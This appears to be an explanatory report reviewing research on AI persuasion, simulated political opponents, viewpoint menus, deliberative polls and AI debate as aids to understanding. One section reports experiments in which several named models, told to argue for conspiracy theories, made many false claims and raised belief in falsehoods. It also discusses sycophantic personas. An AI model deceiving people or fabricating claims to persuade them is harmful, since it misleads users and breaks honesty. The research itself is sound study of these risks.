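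Fisher's experiment gives little sign that people discount a biased AI without being told about the bias, though some may. About 54% of those who talked to a slanted AI noticed the slant, and the AI seemed to influence them as much as it influenced the rest. This is weaker evidence than DiGiuseppe and Robison's because the groups were small and the experiment didn't control who noticed. A warning before the conversation may also reduce the AI's influence more than a suspicion that forms partway through.

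The AI's reputation for neutrality can't explain all of its influence either. Waldron mentions another experiment in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

### Moving people towards a falsehood

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), the study that most raised hopes for AI persuasion, also concerned conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's specific reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later, whereas the shifts in support for candidates had mostly faded after one month.

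That looked like evidence that argument tends to move people towards the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. Unless otherwise noted, the AI was allowed to make things up.

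| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it. People who heard it argue for the theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard it argue against, and they didn't see it as more biased. If users rated personas, they might rate a misleading one above an accurate one.

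An instruction to be accurate reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote the theories by about two thirds but barely affected its ability to argue against them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI started gathering accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even without the instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince.

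Accuracy didn't completely solve the problem, because true statements can mislead when they leave out context. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker would find little to correct, raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation.

A correction reversed the effect in the short run. After hearing GPT-4o argue for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims, and they ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. They also seemed less convinced than their ratings suggested. The AI's arguments for a theory did not make people much more willing to post in support of it, while its arguments against a theory made them far less willing to do so.

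Nearly all the results in these experiments depend on having a right answer to compare beliefs with. When a supporter of rent control moves 10 points towards the landlords' side, a fact-check can't settle whether she is better informed. In Lin's and Hackenburg's experiments, the AI could move people in either direction, depending on which side the researchers had assigned it. If personas on opposite sides of a question can each move the same user by 10 points, she can't tell from the movement which of them is right.

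### Being moved and knowing both cases

A persona that argues the other side is still a single advocate. The tenant who rates her support for rent control at 70 might move to 60 after ten minutes with a persona that argues for landlords. She has heard perhaps a dozen claims, almost all for one side, and has probably checked none of them. Measured by extremity, her view has improved because it is closer to 50. But an agreeing persona that gave a landlord a dozen claims for his side would be doing the same thing to him, and critics would call that entrenchment.

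One sign that a user has learned something is that she can use it later, for example to explain which of the new claims matter most, how a supporter of rent control would answer them, and what evidence would decide between the two sides. Another sign is that her view doesn't just follow whichever persona she spoke to last. If her rating goes from 70 to 60 after the landlords' persona and back to 70 after the tenants' persona, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether she weighed two good arguments or was just swayed by each persona in turn.

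The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions, so they provide little evidence about how well people understand those who disagree with them. Walter asked people to rate this understanding in themselves, and the bot that argued for the middle position raised their ratings, but feeling that one understands an opponent is easier than showing it. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) uses a stricter measure, in which people state their opponents' reasons and the opponents judge the result.

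Persuasion can still be a step towards understanding. Ethan Porter, one of the two researchers who looked for backfire on 52 issues, told Scientific American that the new AI experiments show people don't reject facts just because the facts contradict their beliefs. Someone who finds that the other side has a few good points may be more willing to hear the rest, or may stop there because she feels she has heard both sides.

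### The people who would choose to listen

In all these AI experiments, the researchers decided who would hear the opposing case, whereas menu users would decide for themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues call this choice perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may also be the hardest to get people to start. Levy's users had to accept the subscriptions, so his results, which were modest, come closer to showing what happens when people are willing to hear the other side.

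People who pick an opposing persona could be easier or harder to persuade than the average participant. A supporter of rent control who has doubts about it might choose the landlords' persona and be ready to change her mind. A campaigner preparing for a council meeting might choose the same persona to find weaknesses in its arguments, and improve his replies without changing his opinion.

Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Party, ideology and age made no clear difference. In Lin's experiments, the voters who knew least about politics moved furthest. People who open a menu of political personas probably use AI a lot and follow politics, so the published effects are more likely to be too high for them than too low. Nobody seems to have measured this, but researchers could do so with the choice-and-assignment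 design from the experiments on partisan news.

Even a large effect on individuals produces a small average change if few users talk to an opposing persona. If 25 of every 100 users have one such conversation and each moves 10 points, the average change across all users is 2.5 points. If a third of that remains after a month, the average is about 0.8 points.

Repeat visits to an opposing persona would help, but experiments on enjoyment suggest users may not make them. Walter's participants liked and trusted the validating bot more than the one that tried to change their minds. In Hackenburg's experiments, people kept talking to an AI that disagreed with them for longer than they had to, but they had already agreed to take part in a paid survey. A menu user who finds the landlords' persona tiresome can go back to the tenants' persona with one click.

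## Whether AI helps people understand their opponents

A user can talk with an opposing persona without changing her view and still learn more about why other people reject it. Understanding opponents in this sense requires being able to give their reasons as they would give them, and judging accurately what they are like and how many of them hold each belief.

### Imagining a view and hearing it

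Psychologists distinguish perspective-taking, which means imagining how a question looks to someone else, from perspective-getting, which means hearing the view from someone who holds it. For example, a tenant could try to imagine her landlord's worries (perspective-taking) or ask him what they are (perspective-getting).

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt another person's perspective helped them judge what that person thought or felt. They concluded that accurate understanding requires learning the other person's perspective from them rather than imagining it. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, warns that imagining the other side's view can drive people in a conflict further apart. People also seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method of understanding others, according to *Through a looking glass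 darkly*.

Talking to a persona falls somewhere between imagining an opponent's view and hearing it from someone who holds it, because the user hears the view from a program that imitates such people. If the program imitates landlords poorly, for example, she may understand them no better than if she had guessed.

Brand and colleagues ran an ideological Turing test in which 600 people in the UK gave three reasons for each side of a dispute about veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit. Other participants then rated how much they agreed with the reasons. A vegan, for example, passed if meat-eaters agreed with her reasons for eating meat at least as much as with those of real meat-eaters. Mutual understanding was high on all three topics, and people who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

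*Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that American partisans also do well, with each side able to write a convincing 100-word statement about why it belonged to the other. Students did less well in a 1972 experiment described by Econlib. Supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War both rejected more of the statements their opponents had written for them than of those their own side had written.

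People can know their opponents' reasons and still badly misjudge how common those reasons are. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans to rate from 1 to 5 how much they cared about buying environmentally friendly products, and to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer. Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats guessed 2.16, mistaking a mildly supportive group for an opposed one. Republicans came closer, guessing 3.96 for Democrats, who averaged 4.15.

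### Ten minutes with a simulated opponent

The same 500 people then spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o what the other party thought about environmental policy. GPT-4o had instructions to answer as a typical member of that party. Their guesses became 0.39 points more accurate on average. They also felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone in this trial talked to the bot, so answering the same questions twice may explain some of the improvement.

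The evidence on warmth is better because Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated the warmth test with comparison groups. Democrats who had talked to a simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100. Those who had debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders, rated them at 17.

A further trial tested whether people would then choose to talk to a real opponent. After discussing immigration for five minutes with a bot that took the opposing side, 67% of participants chose a short conversation with someone from the other party over spending three minutes thinking about their own death. After the chat about cats and dogs, 61% made the same choice.

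Among 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute chat with a simulated Republican raised warmth toward Republicans by almost 10 points immediately afterward. A week later, the difference was about one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero in the planned analysis, though a second analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained.

Simulated opponents might reach people who would refuse to talk to a real one. On average, participants put up with 9.7 minutes of thinking about death to avoid three minutes with a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid an AI. The medians were nearly equal, at 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so the typical participant minded both about the same, and most of the difference in the averages came from a minority who dreaded the human.

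When a language model scored the conversations, the opposing bots differed from the cats-and-dogs bots mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly they were. Perhaps people warmed to the other party because the bots didn't fit their stereotypes of it.

### When party and opinion don't match

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, directly tested the effect of surprise. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then discussed it with them for up to four exchanges. The researchers independently varied which party the chatbot spoke for and whether it agreed with the participant. A Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot that spoke for Republicans and also opposed them, or to one that spoke for Democrats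 and supported them.

The table compares three of the combinations with the fourth, an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party.

| Outcome | Own party, disagreed | Other party, agreed | Other party, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation (points) | −3.12 | −5.29 | −3.02 |
| Perceived gap between the parties on the issue (points out of 100) | −4.62 | −9.64 | No clear change |
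| Satisfaction with the conversation (5-point scale) | −0.80 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to have more such discussions (5-point scale) | −0.23 | −0.63 | −0.82 |

Participants began with an affective polarisation of 47.5, because they rated their own party at 74 and the other at 27. The agreeing opponent reduced this polarisation mainly by making people 4.27 points warmer towards the other party. The disagreeing ally reduced it mainly by making them 2.28 points cooler towards their own, which is not what most people hope for from understanding opponents.

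The effect of the disagreeing opponent is doubtful. It disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and they suspect that the chatbot's polite tone produced the effect. Politeness also seems to have hidden a lot of disagreement. Only 54% of the people who talked to a disagreeing ally, and 63% of those who talked to a disagreeing opponent, reported that the chatbot mostly disagreed with them.

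None of the conversations measurably changed how extreme participants' own positions were. Support for political violence and undemocratic tactics didn't change either, though it was low to begin with. Both surprising chatbots affected Democrats, but only the agreeing opponent clearly affected Republicans.

When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, most of the effects had disappeared. The clearest remaining effect was that people who had heard an ally disagree still saw themselves as about 4 points further from their own party on the issue than the comparison group did. They may have learned that their party was less uniform than they had thought.

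Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of each difference arose because the surprising chatbots reduced polarisation and how much because the agreeing ally increased it. This limitation matters less for a menu, since many users would pick an agreeing ally.

A more serious problem is that the perceived gap can shrink without becoming more accurate. The agreeing opponent took whatever position the participant had written down. If a Democrat wanted to ban all private gun ownership, she met a Republican who wanted that too, and may have left with a less accurate idea of what Republicans think.

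### What a party label costs a menu

A menu that offers "conservative" and "socialist" ties each opinion to a political identity, so its users can hear an ally who agrees with them or an opponent who disagrees, both of which are predictable. In an analysis that Kim and colleagues added after planning the study, the two surprising combinations (an ally who disagrees and an opponent who agrees) together lowered affective polarisation by 2.7 points more than the two predictable ones.

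An operator could add personas whose opinions cut across party lines, such as a conservative who supports rent control or a socialist who opposes it. The operator could also let users choose a persona's identity and stance separately. A simpler change would be to have the opposing persona say what it has in common with the user before it disagrees.

It would be a mistake, though, to copy the experiment in the easiest way, by making the opposing persona agree with every user on every issue. Such a persona would be sycophantic, because its stance would depend on who was asking. An honest version would speak for a real minority on the opposing side and state its size. For instance, if three in ten conservatives in a survey supported rent control, the persona could argue their case and mention that most conservatives disagree.

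Users might not welcome this. Participants trusted AI less after any of the other three conversations than after talking with the agreeing ally, and they trusted it least after talking with the two surprising chatbots. They also rated those two as less accurate representatives of their parties.

### What people manage without a persona

Human conversations provide a useful comparison. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes to describe their perfect day. Only some participants knew that their partner supported the other party. They ended up 9 points warmer towards that party's voters than participants who didn't know, but the effect had disappeared three months later.

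In a second experiment, some pairs explained what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. Neither topic measurably changed how warmly they felt. People who discussed their own party's strengths felt less listened to.

Talking about political differences did little between people, but it seemed to work with a simulated opponent. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people engage more openly with an AI because it can't judge them. But the tasks also differed, because Santoro and Broockman asked people to justify their loyalties, while the AI trials asked them to learn how the other side thinks. An operator could encourage the same kind of learning by suggesting questions for the persona, such as "What worries you most about rent control?", instead of inviting users to argue.

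The longest-lasting effects came from personal stories exchanged with human canvassers rather than from chatbots. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020), 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters, mostly about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the immigration experiment, arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged stories with voters and listened without judging them, hostile attitudes fell slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations, and stayed lower for at least four months.

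*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice for at least three months, which the researchers initially attributed to perspective-taking. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), they removed the prompts to imagine another person's situation and found that hearing about someone's experience worked just as well on its own.

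An AI persona has no experiences of its own, so any personal story it tells, such as one about growing up in a rented flat, is made up. But it could share real people's stories, for example by quoting landlords who had agreed to share their accounts. In one of the 2020 experiments, canvassers only showed voters a video of somebody else's story, and that also reduced prejudice. Nobody has shown that this works when a chatbot shares the stories, or when the stories come from political opponents.

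AI can also help real opponents talk to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for live text chats in October 2022. In some chats, GPT-3 offered one of the two people three rewordings of some of their messages. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged it as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they used about two thirds of them.

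The suggestions mostly benefited the assisted writers' partners. In chats with at least one suggestion, these partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for respect and understanding. They were also 2.5 points more willing to give opponents in general a fair hearing, and about 6 points more willing in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions. The suggestions had no effect on participants' views of gun laws, and the benefits were gone nearly three months later.

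These participants heard the view from someone who held it, so the risk that they were learning about an invented opponent was much smaller. Some risk remained because GPT-3 wrote some of the courteous wording. A person who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may credit her opponent with sympathy he would not have expressed himself.

### Whether the simulated opponent is a caricature

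If a persona exaggerates its side's views, users could become surer of a stereotype after a pleasant conversation with it. The personas researchers have tested do exaggerate. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini detailed partisan profiles and compared its answers with real survey responses. The simulated partisans were more polarised than the real ones, and attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. Removing political details from the profiles made the simulated partisans too mild, and no version matched all three benchmarks.

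Exaggeration also affects style. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), simulated social-media users wrote hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often as real users did. A reader could easily mistake such slogans for a sign of authenticity.

Other errors go in the opposite direction. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found that long, consistent life stories brought simulated partisans closer to survey data than shorter descriptions did, but these personas rarely gave the extreme judgments that some committed partisans give. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models playing politicians stuck to their assigned positions better when those positions were centre-left. A menu built on such models could portray a socialist more convincingly than a conservative.

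The bots in Lira Luttges and colleagues' first conversation trial were also too extreme, but they still made people more accurate about their opponents. On the five-point environmental scale, the simulated Republican scored 3.08, which is well below the real Republican average of 3.73 but much closer to it than the Democrats' guess of 2.16.

Republicans had less to gain, because their average guess of 3.96 was already closer to the real average of 4.15 than the simulated Democrat's score of 4.58 was. They still became slightly more accurate, which can happen because the real average lay between their guess and the bot's score. A Republican who started at 3.96 and moved 30% of the way towards the bot's score would land almost exactly on the real average, but one who moved more than about 60% of the way would end up further from it than before. A distorted persona is therefore safest for users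 who are already badly wrong or who move only part of the way towards it.

Many of these tests used small or old models, and newer models may portray people's views more accurately. Even with better models, one persona would still stand for millions of people who disagree among themselves. A "typical Republican" persona may match the average Republican's views and still leave users thinking that all Republicans share them.

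### Letting the portrayed group decide

One way to answer the caricature objection is that the groups could write or approve their own personas. Users are poor judges of a persona's accuracy because they tend to look for what they expect. Kim and colleagues' participants rated the predictable chatbots as more accurate representatives, so a caricature that matched a user's stereotype might well seem realistic.

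Brand and colleagues' test would suit this purpose with little change. An operator could collect reasons for rent control from the socialist persona and from real socialists, mix them, and ask other socialists how far they agreed with each. The persona would pass if they agreed with its reasons at least as much as with the real socialists' reasons. Repeating the test with ordinary supporters as well as activists would help catch a persona that only activists find accurate.

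People may approve of a persona because it flatters them, for example by giving their group's best arguments and leaving out its less respectable beliefs. The approval test also covers the persona's reasons but not how common each opinion is, so the operator would still need survey data to stop the persona from presenting a fringe opinion as the common one. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect bots adjusted to such data to correct misperceptions better than theirs did.

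Users may misunderstand even an approved persona. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, turned the test into a game in which 203 people defended either their own side or the opposing one, in a debate or in writing. A menu could include a similar exercise, in which the tenant argues the landlords' case after talking to their persona. Real landlords would have to mark her answer, because the persona could judge only how much she sounded like the persona itself.

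## What balanced debates and deliberative polls do

Users of a viewpoint menu can skip the other side, but the organisers of a debate or deliberative poll make sure that everyone in the room hears more than one case. These formats give a rough idea of what a menu could achieve if its users always listened to several personas.

### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary poll records people's opinions on an issue even if they have hardly thought about it. A deliberative poll tries to find out what they would think after considering it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

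1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and ask for their opinions before telling them anything about the issues.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members disagree with one another checks it for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, in small groups that the organisers form at random. A moderator steers each group through both sides' arguments without revealing a view.
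4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the briefing or joining the discussions. Discussion participants don't vote or try to reach a joint decision, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

The first national deliberative poll took place in Manchester in 1994, when about 300 people from across Britain discussed crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) report in *Considered Opinions* that the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison would reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. They linked such changes partly to what people had learned.

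### America in One Room

The best-known American example is America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout. Another 844 voters formed the control group.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, the parties started far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows average ratings for six of the 26.

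| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
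| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. Some shifts were large. Republican support for first making undocumented immigrants go home fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62% to 21%. The gap between the parties widened slightly on the Green New Deal.

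Parties can move closer together without becoming more moderate. On most of the proposals, only one party moved towards the middle. Democrats became more opposed to admitting fewer refugees, for example, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved even more in the same direction. On the trade agreement, both parties' averages ended up further from the midpoint than they had started, because Republicans crossed to the Democrats' side. A researcher who measured only extremity would have to count this convergence as polarisation.

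Participants also became much warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings didn't rise. People who began with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. Fishkin and colleagues suggest this may be because they had previously had the least serious contact with the other side.

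### What remained a year later

Most of the changes in opinion didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single liberal-to-conservative score. Ten months after the weekend, participants had moved a long way back towards their original positions, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's.

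The researchers don't consider this a failure, since a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes a menu will permanently broaden people's views.

The results for voting were different. Shortly before the 2020 election, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, while participants favoured him by 28.2. Survey dropout doesn't explain the difference. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged citizens. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions worth listening to. More of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress, though this knowledge hadn't improved during the weekend, so they seem to have kept learning on their own afterwards.

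The gap is somewhat suspect because it is much larger than the effects of AI advocates on American voters, and because the proposed explanation assumes that no unmeasured factor made some people both more engaged and more likely to vote for Biden. But if even part of the gap is real, balanced discussion can have a lasting influence without leaving people in the political middle.

### Deliberation with an automated moderator

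Bringing people to a hotel for a weekend is expensive, so Fishkin's team has tried to replace the human moderator with software. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report on a 2021 online deliberative poll about climate and energy. The 962 participants met by video in 104 groups, and 661 other people formed the control group.

The software gives each speaker 45 seconds, prompts people who have been quiet and steps in when someone is uncivil. It also takes the group through the arguments for and against each proposal. It asks the members whether they have covered both sides, rather than deciding by itself when a discussion is complete. Participants rated it at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators.

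Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

Fishkin and colleagues also scored people from 0 (most in favour of climate action) to 10 (least in favour) on the 27 most divisive questions. Their basic model estimates the effect of taking part, compared with the control group, as

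0.226 − 0.170 × starting score

Someone who started at 2 would therefore move about 0.1 points towards climate action, while a sceptic who started at 8 would move about 1.1 points. This would bring them about one point closer together.

A year later, the effect on voting depended on how important people considered climate. Among those who considered it the most important issue, participants were about 10% more likely than the control group to want Democrats to control Congress; among those who considered it unimportant, participants were 23% less likely. Deliberation seems to have connected people's votes to their opinions on climate instead of pushing everyone towards one party.

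### When everyone in the group agrees

Discussion can also push people apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought 63 Coloradans together in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

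Psychologists call this group polarisation, and Cass Sunstein, one of the three researchers, calls discussion among the like-minded enclave deliberation. He gives two explanations for its effects:

- **Shared arguments.** Suppose six supporters of rent control each know three arguments for it that the others haven't heard, and all six know the same argument against it. If they share everything, each of them hears 15 new arguments in favour and none against.
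- **Social comparison.** A woman who thinks of herself as a firm supporter may find that the rest of the group is firmer. She then moves further out to keep her place among them.

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) reports a Finnish experiment that compared discussion in like-minded and mixed groups. The researchers surveyed people around Turku about immigration and excluded those with moderate views. They then randomly assigned supporters and opponents of immigration to groups that either shared their view or contained four people from each side. In spring 2012, all 207 participants heard the same factual briefing, and a moderator read every group the same rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views.

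The table shows how far opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 14, where a positive number means becoming more favourable to immigration.

| Starting view | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | +0.67 | +1.80 | +0.50 |
| For immigration | +0.29 | −0.06 | −0.51 |

The opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only to one another, the reverse of what happened in Colorado. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that deliberative rules restrain group polarisation.

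The control group makes this less clear, because both sides in it drifted towards the middle without any discussion. The researchers suggest that answering the surveys made people think about immigration, but some drift was also likely because the researchers had selected people with clear views at the start. Compared with the control group, opponents in like-minded groups moved by only about 0.2 points, while supporters ended up about 0.8 points further from the middle. The briefing and rules may have stopped opponents from hardening their views, but they don't seem to have done the same for supporters.

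The experiment also had no like-minded groups that talked without rules. Another Finnish study, *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, made that comparison by assigning like-minded groups to talk either with or without deliberative norms. Only the groups without the norms became more extreme. In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues likewise credit discussion rules combined with moderation for counteracting polarisation.

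A persona that agrees with the user but must present both sides somewhat resembles these well-run groups. It supplies the missing arguments, as Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots partly did, so its users' views should be less likely to harden. Social comparison should also be weaker, because the user isn't trying to keep the respect of a group of friends.

A persona that shares the user's view but presents both sides probably won't change many minds. In Finland, opponents of immigration moved nearly three times as far in mixed groups as in like-minded ones, although both had the same briefing and rules. Such a persona might be enough if an operator only wants users to know the facts on both sides, but an operator who wants them to reconsider their views would do better to add a persona that disagrees with them.

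Some people in the Finnish experiment became more extreme, and others became more moderate. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found that the two groups didn't differ in social background, thinking or emotions. The researchers object to treating moderation as the good result and polarisation as the suspicious one.

### Candidates on the same stage

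Candidate debates offer a different kind of balance, because each speaker is one-sided but the audience hears them all. Before Sierra Leone's 2012 parliamentary elections, Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster filmed such debates and screened them at a randomly chosen half of 224 polling centres. Their paper, *Debates* (2020), reports that voters there knew more about politics and the candidates, and were more likely to choose a candidate who shared their views on policy. Candidates who performed best gained about five percentage points.

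The researchers also showed some voters only parts of what a debate contains, and found that both the candidates' policies and their personal appeal seemed to matter. That is slightly worrying for a debate between personas, because the more appealing persona may have the weaker case. Sierra Leonean voters also had little other information about their candidates, so a debate could teach them more than a debate on rent control would teach someone who has followed the issue for years.

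### Two AI advisers against one

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether two opposed AIs help people judge facts better than one. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants first judged whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers or a single copy arguing for one answer. After three rounds, they gave a final answer and wrote down their reasons.

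The single adviser argued for the right answer half the time. The table separates sessions in which the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer from those in which it disagreed.

| Advice | Right at first | Right at the end | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% | 448 |
| One adviser, agreeing with the judge | 60.0% | 61.3% | 225 |
| One adviser, disagreeing with the judge | 62.8% | 58.7% | 223 |

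These conditions are close to the three choices a menu offers, which are to hear both personas, only one that agrees with the user, or only one that disagrees. Judges clearly became more accurate only when they heard both. Their accuracy stayed about the same when they heard only the side they agreed with, and fell slightly when they heard only the other side.

The opponent's poor result combines two large effects. It persuaded 75% of mistaken judges to change their answer when it was right, and half of the correct judges to change theirs when it was wrong. A user who consults an opposing persona to be open-minded also risks being persuaded out of a correct answer, unless she can tell when the persona is wrong.

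The debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident someone is and whether they are right, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always saying "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than judges did with a single adviser.

The debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller and less certain for sceptics, whose beliefs were furthest from the scientific consensus. They finished 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the debate, a difference that could be due to chance, compared with 15.2 points for people with mainstream views.

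A lone adviser who argues for a falsehood half the time is also a weak comparison for debate. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how many judges would end up right with an honest adviser. Suppose 62 of 100 judges are right at first. An honest adviser would agree with them, and about 90% would keep their answer, leaving 56 right. It would disagree with the other 38 and persuade 75% of them, adding 28. In total, 84 would end up right, compared with 70 after the debate. If the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, only about 38 would end up right. By this estimate, a single adviser beats the debate if it is right more than about 70% of the time.

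A debate therefore protects users against a bad adviser. This protection is most useful on a question like rent control, where a user can't easily check whether any single persona is reliable enough to trust alone.

Debate can help more when judges can verify what debaters say. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about stories the judges hadn't read, with a tool that confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy. This fits Milgrom and Roberts' argument that competing sources bring out the truth when listeners can check them.

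### Which ingredient does the work

The main objection to applying these findings to menus is that a menu provides few of the same conditions. The participants in Dallas spent a weekend together, a moderator kept them on the subject, and they had to explain themselves to a dozen people they had got to know. Fishkin and his colleagues rely on research by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others. Someone using a chatbot alone doesn't have to justify their views to anyone and can leave after one sentence.

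Several experiments at least partly separate these ingredients. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* describes a deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. Half the participants first discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then the expansion of a local airport, while the other half discussed the issues in reverse order. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, when all the participants had received briefings on both issues but had discussed only one.

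According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, people who had discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions on it dramatically, while people who had only received the briefing didn't change at all. This may not mean that balanced information does little by itself, because some people may not have read the briefing. The discussion sessions also included questions to experts, so the experiment doesn't show whether people changed because of one another or because somebody knowledgeable answered their questions, which a chatbot can also do.

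Fishkin and his colleagues argue that information alone is likely to backfire among partisans, but the large experiments on backfire contradict them. Information can work when people take it in, and much of a discussion's effect may come from getting them to do so.

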